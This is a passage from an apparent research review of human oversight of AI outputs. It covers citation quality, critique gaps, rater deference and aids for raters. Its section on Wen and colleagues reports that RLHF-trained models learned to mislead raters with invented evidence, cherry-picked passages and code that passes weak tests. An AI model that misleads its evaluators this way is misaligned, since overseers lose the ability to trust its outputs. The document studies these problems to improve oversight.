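Raters then chose the better of two responses. Their instructions were to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false or needed more information to be convinced.

Raters rejected nearly all correct answers that were paired with a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article. Only 3.5% passed both of the raters' checks. GopherCite's best version passed on 80% of a set of short factual questions, close to the 83.5% for answers and passages chosen by people. It passed on 67% of questions that asked for explanations.

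GopherCite writes the answer first and then chooses a quote to fit it. Menick and colleagues point out that a quoted study may seem convincing to someone who doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it. A rater who sees only the quote can judge whether it fits the answer, but can't tell what evidence the model left out.

The researchers also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but other raters, who compared the answers with reference answers, judged only 22.2% both truthful and informative. For example, GopherCite answered that drinking Red Bull gives you wings and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Part of the problem is that a model that must quote a source has difficulty denying a silly claim that no page refutes.

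### Citations that persuade without supporting

GopherCite's raters had to decide whether each quote proved the answer. People who choose the answer they prefer may pay less attention to what the citations contain. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from users of a public website. Each user asked a question, read answers from two anonymous models that could search the web, and could vote for the better one.

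The researchers estimated how strongly features of an answer were associated with winning. Answers with more citations won more often (coefficient 0.209). For about 800 conversations, a language model also compared each claim with the page cited for it. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. On the researchers' normalized scale, an answer one unit ahead of its rival on either measure would win about 57% of otherwise even contests. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

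This analysis can't show that the irrelevant citations caused people to prefer an answer. Answers that make more claims tend to have more citations of every kind, so voters may have preferred an answer because it was fuller. For some of the citations classed as irrelevant, the model had inferred slightly more than the page said. The website also asked users which answer they preferred, not which was more accurate.

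Studies of scientific questions differ on how much the number of citations affects votes. *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that answers with more citations consistently received more votes, and that answers citing fewer but more important works often lost. In *SciArena* (2025), where researchers voted on answers based on scientific literature, voters favored citations that were relevant and correctly attributed, and the number of citations mattered much less than in Search Arena.

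Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalyzed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons, made by 102 researchers who had access to the cited sources. With the length and content of the answers held constant, an answer was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win if its citations were one standard deviation more diverse than its rival's, and 3.5 points less likely to win if it had one standard deviation more citations. Both effects had the same direction in a second dataset of 169 comparisons by annotators who had doctorates or were studying for them. These annotators also penalized answers whose citations didn't match the reference list.

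These voters may have been less impressed by long lists of references because of their expertise, but the statistical controls may also explain some of the difference. Ordinary raters of chatbot answers usually judge subjects outside their expertise, so the Search Arena results may apply better to them. Some of Kim's participants also treated links as a sign of quality.

Unsupported citations are common. In the audit by Onweller and colleagues, at least 94% of the links worked, but the cited pages supported only between 39% and 77% of the claims that the leading commercial models attached to them. The models that produced the most citations also tended to have the least accurate ones. Developers who train on votes that reward the number of citations may therefore encourage heavy citation, which is associated with poor support.

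Claude Opus 4.6 also did worse with more searching. The cited pages supported 80% of its claims at the lowest limit on tool calls and 58% at the highest. GPT-5.4 fell further, and the average drop for the two models was 42 percentage points, which the paper's abstract gives as "approximately 42%".

One rule in the audit may make the models look worse than they are. If a passage ends with a citation, the software attaches that citation to every uncited sentence before it. If the citation was only for the last sentence, the model would then fail on the others. But a reader could also assume that the citation covers those sentences, so the failures are still relevant to raters.

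### Flaws that a model recognizes but does not explain

A critic can also fail to help a rater when it has detected a problem. Because their model both wrote summaries and criticized them, Saunders and colleagues could compare three of its abilities:

- Generation: writing a good summary.
- Recognition: answering yes or no when asked whether a summary contains a flaw.
- Critique: describing the flaw so that a person can see it.

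The gap between generation and critique shows how well the model can find flaws in its own work. The gap between recognition and critique shows how often the model detects a flaw when asked a yes-or-no question but fails to convey it in its critiques.

Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticize. The share of summaries in which people found no flaws was under 15% for the weakest models and over 30% for the best. But the researchers found no clear sign that, as models grew, their ability to critique flaws was catching up with their ability to recognize them. They conclude that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they cannot or do not put into critiques.

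Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model writes 100 flawed summaries. Its yes-or-no answers identify 80 of them as flawed, but its critiques explain the problem convincingly in only 50. Even if the model honestly reports every flaw it can describe, the rater gets no useful critique of the other 50, including 30 that the model's yes-or-no answers identified as flawed.

The developer could show the yes-or-no score along with the critique. The rater would then know that the 30 summaries deserved a closer look, but would have only a verdict without an explanation, which may encourage the rater to defer to the model. A developer could also use the score to decide which answers get a second rater. Neither use of the score would help with the remaining 20 summaries, where the model missed the flaw.

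The measurement does not distinguish a critic that can't describe a flaw from one that has learned not to mention it. It was also made on 2022 models trained to imitate people. Saunders and colleagues say they don't know whether critiques would keep improving with model size if the writer and the critic were both trained with reinforcement learning.

### Training against raters' judgment

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when training rewards a model for seeming right. They used two small open models with 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long texts from QuALITY, a dataset also used in several debate experiments, and argued for its answers. The other wrote programs to solve coding problems.

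The researchers tried two reward models for the question-answering model, one based on people's judgments of arguments about these texts and one based on general preferences between chatbot answers. No large enough set of human judgments existed for the programs, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the raters in a pilot study, who wrote only a few simple tests of their own.

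After training, raters approved more outputs, but the models were barely more accurate. The raters approved many more of the wrong outputs in particular.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved, before and after training | Raters' overall error rate, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
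| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The "false positive rate" that Wen and colleagues report, shown in the middle column, is the share of wrong outputs that raters approved, not the share of correct outputs they rejected (false alarms). Subtracting it from 100% gives the hit rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters caught, which fell from 59% to 35% in the first row.

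For each question, raters saw the full text and the model's argument for its answer, and had three minutes to decide. Programmers had ten minutes and could write tests and run the code. Neither group was given a critique, and no second model checked the work. Lack of effort does not explain the results, because raters of the question-answering model used the full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code.

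The raters' comments suggest that, before training, the question-answering model often invented evidence irrelevant to its answer, or began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, its invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments more consistent. It also picked out passages of the real text that seemed to support a wrong answer. Participants in the experiments by Si, Kim and their colleagues had relied on contradictions to catch wrong explanations, and training made contradictions rarer. Wrong programs from the original model usually failed the first test a rater wrote, while some from the trained model passed every test.

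Models trained on whether the output was actually correct became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused most of the problem. However, the programming reward was deliberately crude, and three minutes is very little time to judge a text of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Results could differ with larger models, or with raters who are paid more or take more time.

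Wen and colleagues list critiques, debate, automatically generated tests and splitting up the task as possible ways to help raters. They note that, apart from the Saunders experiment, most work on these aids had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. Jain and colleagues and Carro and colleagues have since tested some of the aids on people, but neither team trained a model against aided raters' judgments and then checked whether those raters approved more of its errors. Xie and colleagues trained models with a critic's feedback, but did not use people as judges. These studies therefore show how well an aid works on a given set of answers, but not whether it would still work after a model had trained against the people using it.

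### Proposed remedies

The simplest protection is to check quotes word for word. After brief supervised training, GopherCite's model copied its quotes exactly only about 75% of the time. Menick and colleagues then restricted its quotations to text that appeared in the source, which guaranteed exact quotes. The Google DeepMind assistant's output also had to pass a check of this kind. Such checks would have blocked the evidence that Wen's models made up, but not the real passages that they took out of context. A rater could detect some of those passages if the interface showed the text around each quote, but GopherCite's raters saw only the quote and the page title.

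In independent retrieval, a separate system searches for evidence without relying on the sources cited in the answer, so raters can see pages that the answering model overlooked or left out. The closest evidence comes from an experiment with the Google DeepMind assistant, which ran its own searches. Raters did better with its quotes, but the difference may have been due to chance. No group saw the chatbot's own citations, so the experiment can't show how much the independence of the search contributed.

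Independent searches can also find the same bad pages. A retrieval system that searches for the exact wording of a chatbot's claim could have the same problem as Aslett's participants who searched for headlines, so it should probably also search for the original question and for evidence against the claim. This is an inference from people's news searches and would need testing on model answers.

Nakano et al. and Menick et al. both suggest adding a second agent that looks for evidence against the answer, as in debate. This opponent could quote the failed replications that the first model left out. The debate experiments support this idea when raters can't see the source and would otherwise hear only one side. But two copies of the same model may share a false belief, and then neither will find the decisive evidence.

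Using a different model as the critic could reduce this overlap, but the Shi result suggests that much of it would remain even if the critic came from another company. A different model also may not judge citations by what the sources contain. Hou and colleagues gave the SciArena comparisons to three general-purpose open models and one open model trained specifically to judge answers, none of which could open the sources. All four favored answers with more diverse citations more strongly than people did.

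Another option is to train the critic on errors that current critics miss, as OpenAI did with CriticGPT. The developer has to know these errors in advance. Wen and colleagues tried to detect errors from a model's internal activity instead of asking it for a critique. Their detector worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own models.

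A developer can measure the overlap before choosing a critic. Trained fact-checkers label a sample of the answering model's statements, each candidate critic judges the same sample, and the developer calculates the share of wrong statements that each critic accepts. In the invented example, this share was 20% for the independent critic and 68% for the correlated one. The developer should repeat the measurement after retraining the answering model, since training may remove only the errors that the critic can detect.

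## Why raters defer, and what has been tried against it

A critic that shares the answering model's mistakes does the most damage when raters adopt its view. Many do, as they did with the Google DeepMind assistant's reasoning and verdicts. Researchers offer four main explanations: raters may stay close to the first answer they see, skip checking because the effort outweighs the reward, reasonably trust an aid that is usually right, or take fluent text as a sign that its content is true. The cause matters because hiding the verdict at first does little to change the behavior of a rater who is saving effort, and a bonus does little to change that of one persuaded by the text. Much of the evidence comes from tasks involving mazes, meals and interview quotes, where nobody had to look up a fact.

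### Sensible trust and uncritical copying

Following an aid is often a rater's best option. Over the whole Google DeepMind set, the average unaided rater would have gained more than 12 points by copying every verdict. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes more generally that when an AI system is more accurate than people, they can beat their own unaided work by always following it. A gain over unaided raters therefore doesn't show that anyone evaluated the advice.

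Comparing raters with a rule of always following the aid is more informative. Suppose an aid labels statements accurate or inaccurate and is right on a share p of them. A rater rejects a share r of its right verdicts and a share w of its wrong ones. With only two labels, rejecting a wrong verdict always gives the right answer, so

accuracy = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)w

Always following the aid gives p. The rater does better than that only if

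w / r > p / (1 − p)

To be more accurate than an aid that is right 60% of the time, a rater has to reject its wrong verdicts more than 1.5 times as often as its right ones. The ratio has to exceed 9 for an aid that is right 90% of the time, and 19 at 95%. Si's participants rejected 35% of GPT-3.5's wrong explanations and 13% of its right ones, a ratio of 2.7. GPT-3.5 was right 78% of the time, so they needed a ratio above 3.5, and would have been slightly more accurate if they had copied it. On the 280 doubtful sentences at Google DeepMind, raters who saw reasoning and verdicts had a ratio of about 3.2 and needed only 1.5. They did comfortably better than copying, so they were still using their own judgment on some sentences, though they deferred on too many others.

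A rater who copies the aid's answers out of habit will produce the same labels as one who has worked out that copying is worthwhile. They differ when the aid gets worse, because a rater with sensible trust should then rely on it less. At Google DeepMind, raters' trust barely fell as the assistant became less accurate, even when they could see that its confidence was low.

### Suggested labels

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, especially a plausible one. The largest recent test with annotators is *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, in which they labeled themes in conversations rather than judging facts. The researchers gave 410 Prolific workers quotes from community discussions in New York and Boston. The New York quotes were about health and vaccine decisions, and annotators chose from 20 labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Five people labeled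 each quote. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's labels as a line of text, as the same line with a note that the labels came from AI, or already highlighted in the form.

| New York quotes | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that at least four chose | 24% | 56–65% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five chose | 8% | 28–38% |
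| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The highlighted form produced the most unanimous labels. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI made little difference, which suggests that they were not relying on a particular belief about AI. They may still have trusted whoever set up the task to choose good suggestions, so the result doesn't separate anchoring from trust. The suggestions also did not save time, although the aided groups had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were, which may account for part of the difference.

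Annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident and said they understood the task better. The researchers had mixed in test questions on which earlier annotators had agreed almost unanimously. People failed 11.6% of these, and having suggestions did not significantly change that rate. Ordinary attention checks would therefore not have detected that the labels had moved a long way toward GPT-4's.

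The distribution of labels changed too. By majority vote, unaided annotators applied "Basing decisions on data" to 4 quotes, and those who saw GPT-4's text suggestions applied it to 19. An analyst would have called it the rarest personal reason for vaccination decisions using the first set of labels, and one of the more common reasons using the second.

### Benchmarks built from aided labels

A developer might use such labels to score the model that suggested them. The researchers did this using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 when scored against the majority of unaided people and 0.79 when scored against the majority of people who had seen its suggestions as text. Meta's Llama 3.1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when people had seen its own suggestions. For one label, about trust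 in community organizations, GPT-4 rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

Because the themes are subjective, nobody can say which score is more accurate. Annotators choosing among 20 labels probably missed some that fit, and the suggestions may have reminded them of those. But GPT-4 was the same in both measurements, so its score rose entirely because the labels changed.

Factual claims do have right answers, and a hypothetical example shows how the same practice would affect a factual benchmark. Model A judges 80% of claims correctly, model B 85% and raters 80%, and all their errors are independent.

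| Labels used as the benchmark | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | 80% | 85% |
| Unaided raters | 68% | 71% |
| Raters who copy A on half of the claims | 84% | 71% |
| Raters who copy A on every claim | 100% | 71% |

The labels in the last three rows are all 80% accurate. Unaided raters' errors lower both models' scores but leave the better model ahead. When raters copy A on half of the claims, the weaker model leads by 13 points.

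Real models share mistakes, so B would gain something as well. GPT-4's and Llama's labels matched each other better (F1 of 0.62) than either matched the unaided crowd's. A benchmark labeled with one model's help would then tend to overrate models in general, most of all in comparisons with people. A project can guard against this by having separate raters label the evaluation items without suggestions, even if it uses aided labels elsewhere.

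### Saving effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they gain by it. For paid raters, checking may not be worth the time. Suppose a rater earns 12 dollars an hour, about a third of a cent per second, plus 50 cents for each correct label. If the aid is right 90% of the time and checking would catch half of its errors, checking corrects the label in 5% of cases. That is worth an average of 2.5 cents per label, or 7.5 seconds of the rater's time. If the aid is right only 60% of the time, checking is worth 30 seconds. The Google DeepMind raters spent about 144 seconds on a sentence, and most raters get no bonus for accuracy.

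Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea on mazes. Participants chose which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI system that was right 80% of the time. People in pilot tests solved 83.5% of the mazes alone, so neither they nor the system was clearly better. Some participants saw only the recommended exit, and others also saw the path to it highlighted. When the advice was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

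When the system only recommended an exit, people accepted wrong exits more often in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the path made no detectable difference in small or medium mazes, but it led people to accept fewer wrong exits in the largest, which took the most work to solve unaided. In a second experiment, the system gave its path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which is tedious to follow. People accepted more wrong exits with the list than with the highlighted path, and about as many as with no explanation.

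The researchers also tried making the error hard to miss by coloring the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. This was possible because the program had the positions of the walls. A program that could mark factual errors this reliably could correct the verdict itself, without a rater.

For raters too, checking has to take much less effort than doing the task alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking an explanation took about as much effort as answering the question. The same reasoning would explain why Warren's participants, who had the evidence in the same window, checked it far more often than Kim's participants opened links.

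### Fluent text

Two of the experiments on factual claims fit the idea that well-written text persuades by itself. Si's participants called wrong explanations convincing, and wrong verdicts with reasons misled the Google DeepMind raters more than wrong verdicts alone.

The maze experiments are evidence against the idea that the mere presence of an explanation signals competence, because written directions did not make people accept more wrong exits than the recommendation alone did. But a list of directions is not eloquent, so this is weak evidence about paragraphs that cite real web pages.

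Participants in Warren and colleagues' study who trusted the system more also relied more on its explanations (a correlation of 0.26) and less on the evidence documents (−0.29). These correlations are small and don't show whether trust or reliance came first.

### Judging before seeing the aid

If raters anchor on the verdict, it might help to have them commit to a label before they see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other ways of making people think first. The 199 Mechanical Turk participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from about ten options and chose a replacement. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

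In the ordinary conditions, the advice and an explanation appeared immediately. In the others, participants either answered before seeing the advice and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The row for correct advice is calculated from the other two accuracy rows.

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Advice after a forced pause or step |
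|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Advice right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| Advice wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |

The interventions more than tripled accuracy in cases where the AI's advice was wrong, but participants still did far worse in those cases than with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because participants also appear to have rejected more correct advice. Both groups that received advice scored well below the 75% they would have reached by always following it.

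On these figures, making people think first gains 19 points where the aid is wrong and loses about 5 where it is right, so the net effect is positive only if the aid is right less than about 79% of the time. A project that adopted this approach might therefore use it only on items where the aid's confidence is low. Buçinca and colleagues also recommend using such interventions only where they are likely to help.

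The effects of the three interventions did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than a delay. People handled wrong advice best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. Buçinca and colleagues also measured how much each person enjoys mental effort. Among those who enjoy it more, the interventions raised accuracy on wrong advice from 2% to 11%, counting an answer as correct only if both the ingredient and its replacement were right. Among the rest, accuracy rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant.

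For fact-checking, the main drawback of having raters judge before they see the aid is time. They do the whole unaided task and then read the aid as well, so the aid can still improve the label but no longer saves time.

### Confidence, hedges and warnings

Buçinca and colleagues also showed some participants how confident the AI system was whenever it was unsure, but this made no significant difference compared with the explanation alone. The Google DeepMind confidence score and Warren's explanations of uncertainty had similar results on factual claims.

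People do react to confidence, however. Warren's participants used 62.6% of the predictions the model gave with high certainty and 46.5% of the others. This didn't help them because the researchers had made high certainty equally common among right and wrong predictions. A confidence score is useful only to the extent that it is lower when the aid is wrong. Otherwise, showing it makes raters reject right verdicts as readily as wrong ones.

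Hedged wording may work better than numbers. Warren and colleagues cite earlier research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced over-reliance. As with numbers, the hedges need to be selective, because a model that hedges everywhere will also lead raters to reject its right answers. Hedges add almost no reading time.

Warnings are also easy to add, but there is little evidence that they work. Some raters in a Google DeepMind experiment deferred despite being warned. The experiment had no group that received the aid without the warning, so deference might have been greater without it.

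### Paying for accuracy

In a fourth maze experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues had 114 people solve large mazes, paying half of them a bonus of one cent per right answer and the other half 50 cents. Those offered the larger bonus accepted fewer wrong exits. The estimated effect was 0.93, compared with 2.47 for highlighting the path. These figures appear to be log-odds, which would mean the larger bonus cut the odds of accepting a wrong exit by a factor of about 2.5, and the highlighted path by a factor of about 12.

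A bonus did not help aided raters at Google DeepMind, perhaps partly because they had to reach an accuracy target to earn it, whereas the maze bonus rewarded each right answer. Extra effort is also more certain to help with a maze, because anyone who traces one for long enough will find the exit. A rater who searches longer may find only more pages that repeat the error, or may interpret those pages to fit a verdict they have already accepted, as Recchia's participants seem to have done.

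A bonus of 50 cents per correct label would add up to $12.50 an hour at 25 sentences an hour, roughly doubling a typical rater's pay. Raters with a bonus also work more slowly. The maze experiment measured over-reliance only on wrong recommendations, so it can't show whether the larger bonus also made people reject correct ones.

### Planted errors and feedback

A project can check for deference by planting wrong verdicts among the real ones and counting how many each rater accepts. A careful rater who catches 60% of such errors accepts three in a row about 6% of the time and five in a row about 1% of the time. A rater who accepts all five has probably stopped checking, at least if the errors are equally hard. At 25 sentences an hour, judging five planted verdicts takes 12 minutes.

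None of the experiments described here used planted verdicts to monitor raters during ordinary work, so the effect of this monitoring on label quality is unknown. If the planted errors are obvious, raters may learn to catch those and still miss subtle ones. Each planted error also raises the share of wrong verdicts that raters see, which may make them reject more right ones. The correct label for each planted item must be certain, so the project has to pay trained fact-checkers to establish it.

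Telling raters afterwards which of their verdicts were wrong may matter more than catching their mistakes. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzes 74 papers on people working with AI systems, most of which gave participants little chance to learn. People and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone when people received both explanations from the system and feedback on their answers, but tended to do worse when people received explanations without feedback. Few experiments varied feedback directly, so other differences between the studies could have produced this pattern, and the researchers call for experiments that test it.

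### Having people set the criteria

Developers can also avoid asking people to approve a model's labels. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, proposes that experts decide what a good answer must contain and that a model only checks whether each answer contains it. She calls each required piece of information a nugget. The work proceeds in stages:

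1. The expert reads answers from several anonymous systems in random order, highlights important passages and writes notes. No model has suggested anything yet.
2. The model rewrites each note as a self-contained question, which the expert can edit. The expert marks the item as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid.
3. The interface shows which answers the model would match to that item, with the matching quotes and a grade from 1 to 5. The expert can reword an item that matches too much or too little.
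4. The model grades every answer against the full list, and the expert inspects the results.

For the question about ambulances in Japan, an expert might require the answer to say that users pay nothing and not to say that they pay a normal fee. Checking an answer against those two requirements is far easier than researching the claim, and a second person can review each match. The expert also forms an opinion before seeing any verdict.

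Dietz presents a prototype and reports no measurements of accuracy or time, so the method's effect on deference is untested. For factual accuracy, the larger problem is that a chatbot's answer can contain many claims, and the list covers only the errors the expert thought of. Reading the systems' answers first can also anchor the expert on what those answers mention, which is why Dietz randomizes their order. In the last stage, the expert can reweight the criteria after comparing the ranking with an informal impression of the systems, so the result could simply confirm that impression. Writing a list for each question takes expert time, which is worthwhile for a benchmark that many models will answer but not for chatbot conversations that each occur only once.

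### When people and AI together beat both

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, give context for these findings. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. Few involved language models, and the tasks ranged from medical decisions to recognizing birds. The paper measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results, with a correction for small samples.

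| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 |
| The same, where people alone beat AI alone | 0.46 |
| The same, for choosing between given options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content | 0.19, not significant |

The comparison with the better of the two is slightly harsh, because picking the higher of two noisy averages tends to overstate how good the winner is. That bias alone would not explain why the result changes sign depending on whether people or the AI system are stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the advice. They cite an experiment that used the same interface for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI system alone scored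 73%, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, the system again scored 73%, people 81%, and the two together 90%.

Labeling facts means choosing between given options, and current models often do it better than ordinary raters. Both facts predict that a rater working with a model will do worse than the model alone. Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference on average. The experiments varied so much that their averages are a poor guide to any particular project, and in almost all of them a person made the final decision after seeing the system's advice. Only three experiments assigned people and the system separate parts of the task in advance, which is too few to show a reliable gain.

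In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers, while the researchers checked samples of 30 at each step. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that had measured the AI system by itself, so we can't tell from the other 91% whether the people added anything.

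In the newer data, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, but the researchers report no such link for the comparison with the better of people alone or AI alone. This pattern would be expected if explanations mainly persuade people to follow a stronger model. Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results on both comparisons (p = .031 for beating the better of the two). This association is exploratory, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, but it fits the routing result at Google DeepMind. Crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, so projects that recruit raters online may see smaller gains.
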